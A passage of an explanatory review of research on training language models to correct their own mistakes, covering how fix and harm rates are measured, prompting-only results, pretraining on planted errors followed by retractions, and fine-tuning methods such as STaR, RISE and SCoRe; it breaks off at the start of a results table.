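# Training language models to recover from their own mistakes

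## What it means for a model to correct itself, and how that is measured

In research on language models, self-correction means that a model changes its own wrong step or wrong answer into a right one. Mistakes are awkward to undo because a language model produces text by next-token prediction. It takes all the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, appends it and repeats. It can't delete earlier tokens, so a mistake in the third line of a calculation becomes part of the input for the fourth, and the most likely continuation of a wrong line is often another line that builds on it. The model can correct the mistake only by writing more text, such as a retraction, a recheck or a second solution.

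Current models usually write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. This text, called the chain of thought, gives a model more chances to make mistakes and more room to correct them. Developers shape it mainly through two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example texts, so developers who want it to correct itself include corrections in the examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program checks each one and rewards those that are correct, and training makes the model more likely to write similar text.

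On-policy data is text that a model produces in its current state of training, while off-policy data is text from another model, a program or an earlier version of the same model. Reinforcement learning can change a model a great deal, so developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and it grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference model. Training then maximizes the average of *reward − β × KL*, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

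### Kinds of correction

When a model writes a program and an interpreter returns an error message, the message shows that the program has a mistake. Search engines, human reviewers and other models can also supply this kind of outside feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines the harder case, intrinsic self-correction, as a model reviewing its own answer without any outside indication that something is wrong. Confusing the two cases leads to false conclusions, because a model with a good checker attached can look like a model that catches its own errors.

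Corrections also differ in when they happen. In most experiments, the model finishes an answer and a second prompt then asks it to look again, which gives two attempts to compare. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this post-hoc correction. They distinguish it from correction during generation, which works on intermediate steps, such as when a model breaks off its chain of thought to retract a line. Corrections during generation are harder to count because there is often no earlier answer to compare with the final one.

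*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that shows why self-correction is hard to measure. Google's model PaLM 2 had to sort four words alphabetically. It dropped one of them, "hypochlorite", in its fourth step, then gave all four in the right order in its fifth. Nothing in the output noted the mistake, and a program that graded only the final answer would not have recorded it.

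Noticing an error and repairing it are separate abilities, and Tyen and colleagues measured them separately. They collected 2,186 solutions by PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle. Human annotators marked the first faulty step in each, though a program did most of the marking for one kind of puzzle. The researchers then asked five models to find that step. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct, while annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the same puzzles. To test repair, the researchers cut PaLM 2's solution off just before the faulty step, had the model write a different step, and let it continue. Depending on the puzzle, between 18% and 44% of the solutions with wrong answers then reached the right one. When the researchers cut at a random step instead, between 5% and 22% did.

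A model can also correct an error that it has not noticed. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave models their own wrong solutions to grade-school word problems. Claude 3 Haiku, a small, older model, judged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions to be wrong, but it corrected 43 of the 148 when a prompt told it to check its work and fix any errors. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions and corrected 45. Solving a problem again sometimes produces the right answer even if the model has not found an error. Newer models still miss many errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in code, documents and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the model caught about 28% of them when it reviewed the work in the same session.

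### Counting repairs and losses

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, who introduced a two-attempt training method called SCoRe, set out a convenient group of measures. They start from accuracy at the first attempt and accuracy at the second. The wrong-to-right share is the percentage of all problems whose answer changes from wrong to right between the two attempts, and the right-to-wrong share is the percentage that changes in the other direction. Problems that stay right or stay wrong do not affect the total, so:

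*second-attempt accuracy = first-attempt accuracy + wrong-to-right share − right-to-wrong share*

The net gain over first-attempt accuracy equals the share of all problems that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. Another measure, the fix rate, is the percentage of initially wrong answers that the model then corrects.

A hypothetical example shows why the net gain alone is not enough to measure self-correction. A model attempts 1,000 problems and gets 600 right the first time. When it reviews its answers, it corrects 50 of the 400 wrong ones and changes 100 of the 600 right ones to wrong answers. Two teams then train copies of this model using different methods, neither of which changes the first attempt.

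| | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first attempt | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong to right | 50 | 140 | 50 |
| Right to wrong | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Right at second attempt | 550 | 640 | 640 |
| Net gain (percentage points) | −5 | +4 | +4 |
| Fix rate | 12.5% | 35% | 12.5% |

Both teams can report that a loss of 5 points has become a gain of 4. Model A now corrects almost three times as many errors as it did before training, but still changes just as many right answers to wrong ones. Model B no longer changes right answers to wrong ones, but corrects exactly as many errors as before. Model B's improvement is useful, but it falls short if the team's goal was a model that fixes its mistakes.

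Kumar and colleagues found something close to Model B when they tested ordinary fine-tuning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of their base model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, fell 11.2 points between the first attempt and the second. After SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones, accuracy rose 1.8 points between attempts. The share of answers that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 3.6%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only slightly, from 4.6% to 5.4%.

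The net gain also depends on how good the model was to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes it as

*net gain = (1 − A) × fix rate − A × harm rate*

where A is first-attempt accuracy and the harm rate is the percentage of initially right answers that the model spoils. On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, the procedure that Tyen and colleagues used had a fix rate of 43.9% and a harm rate of 6.7%. They worked out what those rates would do elsewhere: a model that started at 50% accuracy would climb to 68.6%, and a model that started at 99% would drop to 92.8%. A strong model has few errors to repair and many right answers to lose.

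A high fix rate does not prove that the model found its errors. If the second attempt ignores the first and solves the problem again with the same skill, then over many problems it will turn about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, and the fix rate may still be high. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models' answers with and without an added cue to reconsider. On crosswords, the second pass corrected 5,380 wrong answers and made 5,004 right answers wrong, which is close to what fresh tries would give. On mathematics, it corrected 50,574 and made 23,500 wrong, so it did better than fresh tries would, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether the model found its errors or benefited from extra reasoning.

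### How training goes wrong

One of three recurring failures in training self-correction is distribution mismatch, in which the mistakes in the training data differ from the ones the model makes itself. Off-policy data makes this more likely. Kumar and colleagues saw the mismatch develop during fine-tuning. As training went on, their model corrected more of a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but fewer of its own.

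Behavior collapse occurs when training produces a model that gives its best first answer and then changes little or nothing. Rewarding only the final answer allows this, because a model gets the same reward for repeating a right first answer as for correcting a wrong one. Fine-tuning can also cause it. When Kumar and colleagues added training examples in which a right answer stays right, one of their models scored 55.0% on both attempts, with wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong shares of zero.

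Cosmetic revision is text that looks like checking or correcting but leaves the error in place or merely confirms the answer. Models can easily learn phrases such as "wait, let me verify" from examples, so counting them is weak evidence of self-correction. A better method, used in *First Try Matters* (2025), is to extract every candidate answer from a chain of thought, compare each with the next, and count only changes from wrong to right as corrective. Final accuracy in those tests depended mostly on whether the first candidate was correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) instead inserts a known error and tests whether the model repairs it.

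### Correction by prompting alone

Early attempts at self-correction relied on prompts, without training. In 2023, papers introducing Self-Refine, Reflexion and RCI reported that models improved their answers when prompted to criticize and rewrite their work. Huang and colleagues re-examined these results and found that RCI and Reflexion had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The loop ended once an answer was right, so the model never had a chance to change it to a wrong one.

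Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the correct answers were used to decide when it should stop revising. Without that help, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round of review and 74.7% after two. GPT-4, on a sample of 200 problems, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% over two rounds. GPT-3.5 lost far more on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, where a single review lowered its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. They suspected that the wrong options there looked so plausible that a request to reconsider led the model to switch to one of them. Accuracy also fell with all three wordings of the review prompt they tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2.

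Self-Refine's problem was instead a weak first prompt, at least on one constrained writing task. With that prompt, correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put full instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found both faults in other studies. They concluded that no major work had shown successful correction by prompting alone, under fair conditions, in general tasks. They identified feedback as the bottleneck, because models could revise well enough when given a reliable account of what was wrong but could not reliably produce that account themselves. The exceptions were tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Fine-tuning worked, though often with more than 100,000 training examples.

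Changing the prompt mostly traded one kind of error for another. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested three prompts on Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over three benchmarks. When they simply repeated the question, the model kept 90.9% of its right answers and corrected 29.3% of its wrong ones. A prompt that encouraged confidence raised the first figure to 96.2% but lowered the second to 14.6%. A prompt that urged criticism lowered the first to 67.8% and raised the second to 48.7%. They found that improving both at once was hardly possible without fine-tuning.

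Newer results are less bleak but vary greatly by task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models on logic, reasoning, expert knowledge and word games. Pooled over the models, a second pass helped on every benchmark. It helped most on Boolean satisfiability, where the model must set variables to true or false so that a whole formula holds. Anyone can check a proposed solution to such a problem clause by clause. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a wrong-to-right share of 22.6% there and a right-to-wrong share of 0.4%. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of the answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

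Across the 23 BBEH tasks, the average gain was larger when answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and when the task needed more reasoning (0.54), as scored by two other language models. Scores rose 16.2 points on zebra puzzles and fell 4.3 on movie recommendation. Part of this pattern may reflect the familiar problem of a weak first prompt. For open-ended BBEH questions, the first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine" and return the exact string, while the later prompts asked for a critique and then for reasoning. Some of the gain could therefore come from the model reasoning for the first time rather than reconsidering earlier reasoning.

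Other recent gains are open to the same doubt. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) reports that Self-Refine raised average accuracy on GPQA, a four-option science test, from 18.6% to 40.7%, but the starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing. In Zhang's tests of 29 open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues had measured the older Llama 3 8B at 71.0% on that benchmark at the first attempt, so the gain seems to reflect an unusually low starting score more than skill at correction. Zhang also found that revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal inference, though the procedures varied from model to model.

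Frontier models still have this problem on questions that are hard to check. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave five of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, 248 decisions from real research projects. Each decision was between an AI agent's original plan and a senior researcher's correction, and the selection favored cases on which models' answers had varied. When prompted to reconsider without feedback, the models corrected 422 wrong choices and changed 302 right ones to wrong ones, and average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0%. A further review corrected 264 and changed 305 to wrong ones. The first review raised accuracy because the models had more wrong answers than right ones to change, not because they judged well which answers to change. Pooled over the five models, the counts from that review give a fix rate of about 28% and a harm rate of about 31%.

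## Pretraining on mistakes followed by retractions

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Little of that text shows anyone correcting a mistake, because writers usually delete the errors they notice. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Physics of Language Models* that this is one reason models don't correct their mistakes as they write. They tried adding retry data, which is training text in which a retraction and the right step come immediately after each wrong step.

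It was far from obvious that pretraining on mistakes followed by retractions would help. A model in pretraining learns to imitate its training text, so text full of errors might teach it to make more of them. Error-free text also seems like a better use of a fixed training budget, since the goal is a model that writes correct solutions.

### Arithmetic problems with planted mistakes

Ye and colleagues controlled the errors exactly by using iGSM, a collection of word problems that a program writes in the style of GSM8K. The program also writes the solutions, so it can check every step. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23 (17 + 13 gives 7), so the calculations are easy, and no problem needs everyday knowledge. The remaining difficulty is finding the right order in which to calculate quantities that depend on one another.

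Each sentence of a solution names one quantity and then calculates it. The model's most common mistake is to name a quantity before calculating everything it depends on.

Ye and colleagues added this kind of mistake to clean solutions. Before each sentence, their program inserts a wrong start with a fixed probability *p*, the retry rate. It picks at random a quantity that the solution can't calculate yet, writes the beginning of a sentence about it, and adds a special token, [BACK]. After each wrong start, it may insert another with the same probability, so there are on average *p* / (1 − *p*) wrong starts per correct sentence. At a retry rate of 20%, that is one for every four correct sentences, and at 50%, one for every correct sentence.

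Here is a simplified example in the same format. A school has 17 daypacks and 13 satchels. It has as many lockers as daypacks and satchels together, and twice as many hooks as lockers. How many hooks does it have?

> Define daypacks as p; so p = 17.
> Define hooks as [BACK].
> Define lockers as [BACK].
> Define satchels as w; so w = 13.
> Define lockers as b; so b = p + w = 17 + 13 = 7.
> Define hooks as c; so c = 2 × b = 2 × 7 = 14.
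> Answer: 14.

The planted mistakes are very short. Each one stops at the name, before any wrong number has entered the solution.

The models were small, used the 12-layer GPT-2 architecture, and trained only on these problems. One group trained on problems with up to 15 operations, and its hardest test problems had 20 to 23. Another trained on problems with up to 21, and its hardest had 28 to 32. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct.

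### Detecting a mistake and trying again

Before using any retry data, Ye and colleagues checked whether the internal state of a model pretrained on clean solutions already indicates its mistakes. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads this internal state. To build it, they froze the model and trained only an added simple output layer and a small adjustment to the input layer. Just after the model named a quantity, the probe had to predict whether that quantity could be calculated next.

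It was right 99% of the time over all quantities, but only about 60% of the time on sentences where the model itself had just made its first mistake. The second figure matters more for self-correction, because most cases in the first are ones the model would have handled correctly anyway. Even so, 60% means that there is often a sign of the error. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has to consider many quantities at once before it writes a name, but can focus on a single one afterwards.

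They then used the probe to steer the model. Whenever the probe flagged a mistake after a sentence, the model went back to the end of the previous sentence and wrote a new one, with at most ten retries per solution. On the 23-operation problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 80%. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations, did no better even with 32 candidates. A perfect error detector raised accuracy much more, so the few mistakes that the probe missed lowered accuracy considerably. Regeneration also depends on chance, because the same model samples again from much the same options. Pretraining on retry data raised accuracy on the same problems to about 95%, without a detector or a second pass.

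### Accuracy at equal token counts

Every model in the main comparison trained on the same number of tokens. Retractions use up some of those tokens, so a model with a higher retry rate trained on fewer problems. The table gives accuracy in percent for the runs that put the question after the problem description, along with the average over all tests.

| Retry rate | All tests | 23 operations | 32 operations |
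|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean text) | 91.8 | 77.7 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 93.3 | 83.9 | 86.9 |
| 10% | 94.9 | 90.6 | 87.2 |
| 20% | 96.2 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| 40% | 96.4 | 90.6 | 94.8 |
| 50% | 97.5 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| 50%, wrong starts masked | 97.7 | 94.8 | 96.2 |

Accuracy kept rising, with small dips, as the share of steps with a planted error increased to half. Almost all of the gain came on problems longer than those in training. On problems of the lengths used in training, the model trained on clean text already scored above 99%. More clean problems of the same kind would probably have helped that model little, so the equal-token comparison is a little less demanding than it sounds.

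The last row tests masking as a precaution. Masking leaves chosen tokens out of the loss, the measure of prediction error that pretraining reduces, so the model reads the wrong starts but isn't trained to write them. It made hardly any difference, even at a retry rate of 50%. Ye and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose two quantities are ready at some point and eight are not. At a 50% rate, the two correct continuations share half of the probability, or 25% each, and the eight wrong ones share the other half, or about 6% each. A model that picks the most probable continuation therefore still picks a correct one.

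The trained models retracted very little. After training at a 20% rate, they averaged fewer than 0.3 retractions per problem even on long problems, although a 15-sentence solution in their training data would have contained almost four. At a 50% rate the average rose to between two and four, and masking lowered it. The models mostly retracted more in solutions that ended up wrong, so a retraction did not guarantee a repair. Their correct solutions stayed short, with almost no unnecessary calculations on the standard tests.

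### Why errors might beat clean text

The usual argument for retry data is that a model trained on clean text has no examples of what comes after a mistake, so its first mistake in use leaves it continuing from text unlike its training data. Retry data provides examples of how to recover. Ye and colleagues themselves raise the objection that, with the wrong tokens masked, the model may just be learning the correct steps again.

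Even when the wrong names are masked, retry data contains information that clean text lacks, regardless of the number of tokens. Masking removes a wrong name from the loss but leaves it in the input, so the model still has to predict whether a calculation or [BACK] comes next. In clean text a calculation always follows the name, so the model sees no examples of quantities that aren't ready to be calculated. Retry data includes examples of both kinds.

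This suggests that accuracy could also rise because a model that gets better at telling which quantities are ready may choose better in the first place, leaving fewer mistakes to repair. The two effects can't be separated using the published counts. At a 20% retry rate, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose by 14 points. Each repair needs at least one retraction, and the model averaged just under 0.3 retractions per problem, so repairs could account for all of the gain or little of it. Ye and colleagues do not report how many retractions followed a real mistake, or how often the next attempt was right, so their results include no equivalent of a fix rate. Blocking the [BACK] token at test time would directly test how much of the gain depends on repairs.

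In *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read mass spectrometer measurements and write out the amino acid sequence of a short protein. They planted wrong amino acids in up to 99% of the training sequences, followed each wrong one with a special "reflect" token and the right amino acid, and masked the wrong ones. Even with errors in 90% of sequences, average precision per amino acid rose from 0.704 to 0.788. On human proteins, the share of sequences that were entirely correct rose from 43.3% to 56.3%.

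The model almost never corrected itself, though. It used the reflect token in 4.5% of its outputs, and 12.7% of those uses fixed an error. Another 67.8% repeated the same amino acid, and the remaining 20% or so changed it without fixing anything. The model therefore made repairs in roughly 0.6% of outputs, far too few to explain a gain of 13 points. Zhang and colleagues point to a more likely cause, which is that the planted errors kept the model from memorizing its training set. Its loss on new data started to rise when it trained without them, but kept falling when it trained with errors that changed from batch to batch.

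That explanation doesn't easily apply to iGSM, where the program generated new problems throughout training, so there was no fixed set to memorize. But it makes better accuracy after training on errors weak evidence of self-correction unless someone also counts the repairs.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Pretraining takes a lot of compute, so Ye and colleagues tested whether a model pretrained on clean solutions could later learn to retract mistakes. They first tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular, lightweight form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank. For a 768 by 768 matrix, the size used in these models, full fine-tuning adjusts about 590,000 numbers and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 12,000.

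Training on retry data at a 20% rate gave these averages over all tests:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean pretraining only | 91.8 |
| Clean pretraining, then LoRA at rank 4 | 85.2 |
| Clean pretraining, then LoRA at rank 256 | 91.8 |
| Clean pretraining, then LoRA at rank 128 with masking (best LoRA result) | 92.9 |
| Clean pretraining, then full fine-tuning | 96.9 |
| Pretraining on retry data | 96.2 |

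LoRA made the model worse at low ranks and barely helped at high ranks, even though it used 50% to 100% as many tokens as pretraining. Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as many tokens as pretraining, which doubled the total training. When Ye and colleagues gave a model the same total amount of retry data from the start, it did about equally well.

They conclude that detecting errors and correcting them are very different skills. A small adjustment is enough to detect errors, because the model already contains an internal signal of them. To correct a mistake, the model has to revise its internal calculation and find another way forward, which they conjecture takes large changes to the weights.

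The results fit that account, but the choice of which weights to train could also explain them. Ye and colleagues applied LoRA only to the embedding matrix and to two of the matrices in each attention layer, the part of the model that moves information between tokens. Going from rank 64 to rank 256 raised the average only from 91.1% to 91.8%, so rank was no longer the main limit. LoRA on every layer might have done better. The experiment does show that a model can learn to retract after clean pretraining, though with great difficulty.

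### Errors made from later steps

Inserting a real mistake requires knowing which steps are impossible at each point, and ordinary solutions don't include that information. As a crude substitute, Ye and colleagues took the name of a quantity from a later sentence, inserted it earlier in the same solution, and added [BACK]. Some of these insertions are not errors, because the later step may already be possible at that point.

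At a retry rate of 10%, the fake errors brought average accuracy to 95.5%, compared with 94.9% for true errors. At 50%, the average with fake errors fell to 74.6%, far below that for clean text. This is probably because some fake errors happen to be valid steps, so retracting them trains the model to abandon correct steps. A few such examples do no visible harm, but at a 50% retry rate the model sees many of them. A second substitute for true errors, which drew on any quantity in the problem that had not yet appeared, peaked at 93.5%.

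In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) applied this recipe to a practical task, turning English questions into database queries. They had GPT-4o write out the reasoning behind 9,135 example queries, inserted later steps too early, and marked each with the same [BACK] token. They trained all the weights of OpenCoder 1.5B, an existing coding model, on the result. With clean reasoning steps, accuracy on the standard BIRD benchmark was 54.7%. With retry data, it was 58.7% at error rates of 20% and 30%, and lower at 40% and 50%. A probe distinguished the inserted wrong steps from correct ones with 82% accuracy.

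The 4-point gain is less certain than the reported margins of error suggest, because they come from generating answers five times with one trained model and don't measure variation between training runs. Scores on the hardest questions are erratic, at 36.8% with a 10% rate, 43.3% with 30% and 34.6% with 40%, compared with 39.5% for clean training. LoRA failed here too, with a best score of 50.1%, but Raczkowska and colleagues compared it only with full training on clean data. They didn't report a LoRA run on clean data, so LoRA may do poorly on this task with or without retractions.

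They argue that the model really corrects itself, because it is less confident in the tokens just before [BACK] than in those just after. That shows hesitation in the right places, but their sample outputs are harder to read as correction. In one, the model writes the final step of a query too early, retracts it and inserts a missing step, then does the same thing twice more with the same final step. This looks at least partly like imitation of the training format. In another, the revision is cosmetic. The model retracts a step that limits the results to one row, then writes a step that is labeled as ordering the results but contains the same limit.

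### How much the arithmetic setting leaves out

iGSM has one kind of error. A skipped step is visible in the text above it, since a careful reader can always check whether the needed quantities are there. A misremembered fact offers no such check. The retraction in retry data also comes at once, before the mistake has had consequences, so the model never has to notice that a conclusion looks odd and trace the problem back several steps, as models trained on search traces sometimes must.

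The planted errors also closely matched the models' own, which in this setting were mainly skipped steps. In ordinary text, planted errors may not match a model's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found this distribution mismatch when they planted errors in fine-tuning data, as they report in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. Ye and colleagues do not expect developers to train commercial models on iGSM. They recommend having a model rewrite existing mathematics texts to include mistakes of this type.

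### Correction learned from natural text

Models pretrained on ordinary web text learn some ability to correct mistakes, even when no retractions have been deliberately added to the data. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of the open OLMo-2 models. Each checkpoint received a problem and a chain of thought that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait,". The chain of thought was either the model's own failed attempt or one from another source with an error deliberately inserted.

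Checkpoints reached at least one right answer in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and test when the errors were planted, and in 154 of 240 when the errors were the models' own. One right answer is a lenient standard. With planted errors, accuracy rose steadily with the amount of pretraining (an average correlation of 0.76 with the logarithm of compute). The test with the models' own errors was also harder because it kept only problems that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong.

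When the models worked from their own errors, the rate at which checkpoints explicitly acknowledged a mistake had an average correlation of 0.72 with the logarithm of computing power across the six tests, compared with only 0.36 for accuracy. On GSM8K, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.26. More pretraining made the models much more likely to write that something was wrong, but only somewhat better at correcting it. Essential AI describes this as a natural order in which reflection comes before correction, but it could equally be an early form of cosmetic revision.

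The word "Wait," helped because it sometimes led the model to acknowledge a mistake. When the model did so, its accuracy on planted errors matched that of a prompt ending in "Wait, I made a mistake"; otherwise, accuracy was about the same as with no cue. Pretrained models rarely reconsider what they have written without a cue. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports spontaneous reflection in about 0.6% of one pretrained model's answers to MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, although the model's internal states already differed between reflective and other passages.

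Developers can also add worked reasoning to the pretraining text. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, replacing a fifth of the text with reasoning examples for some of the models. After identical later training, the models that had seen reasoning early kept an average advantage of 19%, and the others did not catch up even with more fine-tuning. This supports the advice to start early, but part of the advantage may come from the quantity of reasoning data, since the replaced text amounts to 200 billion tokens. The comparison also measures only final accuracy, so the early-reasoning models may correct more of their errors or may make fewer.

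Allen-Zhu (2026) gives similar advice in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that includes the iGSM experiments. His models had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on at least a trillion tokens of filtered web text, but none could reliably answer a question that required combining two statements from a short passage. He recommends putting examples of such reasoning into pretraining well before a model has seen that much text. He tested the models before any fine-tuning, so these runs don't show whether later training could have taught the skill.

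Adding reasoning data can also make a model stop correcting itself. *R^3* (2026) describes a model that learned to control robots by reasoning in words. Its developers added a round of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training in which a model reads more specialized text. Before mid-training, the model often second-guessed itself on a set of 30 scenes and sometimes got stuck in loops. Afterward, its reasoning on the same scenes was short and reliable, with no backtracking and most of the formatting failures and imagined objects gone.

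## Fine-tuning on written corrections

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a model, so most attempts to teach self-correction fine-tune an existing model on written corrections. A typical example contains a problem, a wrong answer and a right answer, and the model learns to write the right answer after reading the problem and the wrong one. Such examples are scarce, because people seldom record their corrections and a model that can't yet correct itself writes few good ones. Methods differ mainly in how they deal with this shortage.

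### Pairing wrong answers with right ones

A right answer can serve as a correction even if nobody wrote it as one. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, sampled many answers to each problem and paired worse ones with better ones. They left the model that wrote the answers, the generator, unchanged and trained a second model, the corrector:

1. The generator writes several answers to each training problem, and a program scores them.
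2. The program pairs each answer with every higher-scoring answer to the same problem.
3. The corrector learns to write the better answer after reading the worse one. It sees a pair with a probability proportional to exp(*α* × improvement + *β* × similarity), so a larger *β* favors small edits over fresh solutions.
4. The corrector revises answers from the collection. Its revisions join the collection with their own scores, and the process returns to step 2.

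In one experiment, the models wrote short Python programs to solve GSM8K word problems. The generator, GPT-Neo 1.3B, got 8.6% right, and one pass by the corrector raised this to 21.3%. When the corrector revised only wrong answers, accuracy reached 24.2%. These figures imply a fix rate of about 17% and a harm rate of about 35%. The high harm rate did little damage because the generator had very few right answers to spoil. At the same rates, a generator that started at 50% would have lost almost 9 points.

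Step 4 accounted for a good part of the gain, since accuracy on GSM8K was only 17.6% without it. The preference for similar pairs hardly mattered, as dropping it lowered accuracy on a mixture of four easier benchmarks only from 78.2% to 77.3%. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when answers were also paired with others that were no better.

A corrector could also learn from another model's mistakes. One trained on GPT-Neo's answers raised the accuracy of the much larger GPT-3 Instruct from 36.8% to 45.0%, and one trained on GPT-3 Instruct's own answers did only slightly better, at 45.9%. In that test, though, the correctors received only wrong answers, so they didn't have to identify which answers needed changing.

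### Keeping successful revisions

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model produce its own training data in a related way, although they aimed to improve reasoning and their examples contained no revisions. The model attempts every problem, and a program keeps the solutions that reach the right answer. If the model fails, it gets the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The researchers add these solutions to the training set without the hint, so the set also covers problems the model couldn't solve alone. They fine-tune the original model on the whole set and use the fine-tuned model to collect the next set. After several rounds, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

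Keeping only successes is a simple form of reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the direction of change that most increases the average reward is the average of

*reward × gradient of log probability(solution)*

Wrong solutions contribute nothing, which has the same effect as deleting them.

Kumar and colleagues adapted STaR to self-correction. Their model attempted each problem twice, and they kept only the cases where the first attempt was wrong and the second was right. The kept second attempts are revisions because the model had its first attempt in its context, unlike in pairs sampled separately. They also tested paired SFT, a simpler version of the pairing method that trains a single model both to answer and to correct, and leaves out step 4.

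### Collecting new corrections in each round

Fine-tuning can change the mistakes a model makes, so Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, collected new corrections in every round of training. In their method, RISE, they had the current model attempt a problem several times in a row, using a fixed prompt after each attempt to tell it that the answer was wrong and ask for another. For each attempt, they then obtained a better one, either from a stronger teacher model or, in another version of RISE, by having the current model write 16 candidates and a program pick the best.

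The model then learns to write the better answers after its own failed ones. Training weights each answer by exp(reward / *τ*), where a smaller *τ* favors right answers more strongly. It also adjusts for the average reward on each problem so that easy problems don't dominate. The next round trains the base model again on the data from all rounds so far. Small models often ignored the required format, so the teacher version began with ordinary fine-tuning on a stronger model's multi-attempt solutions.

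In the main tests, the model made five attempts and a majority vote decided the answer. The prompt labeled every attempt wrong, including the right ones, so it gave no information about correctness. Because voting alone raises accuracy, the natural comparison is a majority vote over five independent first attempts. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Model and training | First attempt | Five in a row | Five independent |
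|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, two rounds with a teacher | 37.3 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Mistral 7B, one round with a teacher | 35.3 | 59.2 | 50.6 |
| Mistral 7B before training | 33.7 | 39.0 | 49.4 |
| Mistral 7B, one round on its own answers | 36.8 | 39.5 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 45.3 | 52.5 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, one round on its own answers | 65.6 | 73.8 | 80.7 |

With a teacher, successive attempts scored 4 to 9 points higher than independent ones, so the later attempts benefited from the earlier ones. The teacher's answers alone don't explain this gain. When Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on those answers without the failed attempts, it scored 34.0% after five attempts. They also found that training on corrections of the model's own attempts worked better than training on expert data alone.

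Without a teacher, independent attempts remained better. Training raised Llama 3's first-attempt accuracy by 20 points, but its gain from repeated attempts grew only from 7.2 to 8.2 points. For Mistral, that gain shrank from 5.3 to 2.7 points (the paper reports 6.6, which doesn't match its scores). Qu and colleagues ran only one round of this version and expect it to need more.

They also tracked how a trained model's answers changed over five attempts. The share of answers that went from right to wrong fell with each attempt, as did the share that went from wrong to right. They attribute the second decline to there being fewer wrong answers left to correct. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the model corrected a smaller share of the remaining wrong answers each time. They don't expect the method to help with questions that depend on a fact the model doesn't know, where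 more attempts would only make it more likely to invent an answer.

### Small edits and unfamiliar mistakes

Kumar and colleagues report both shares without voting, which makes their supervised experiments more informative about repair. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash with paired SFT and with the two-attempt form of STaR, then repeated both with added examples in which a right answer stays right. The table gives percentages for 500 MATH problems, with fix rates calculated from the shares.

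| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
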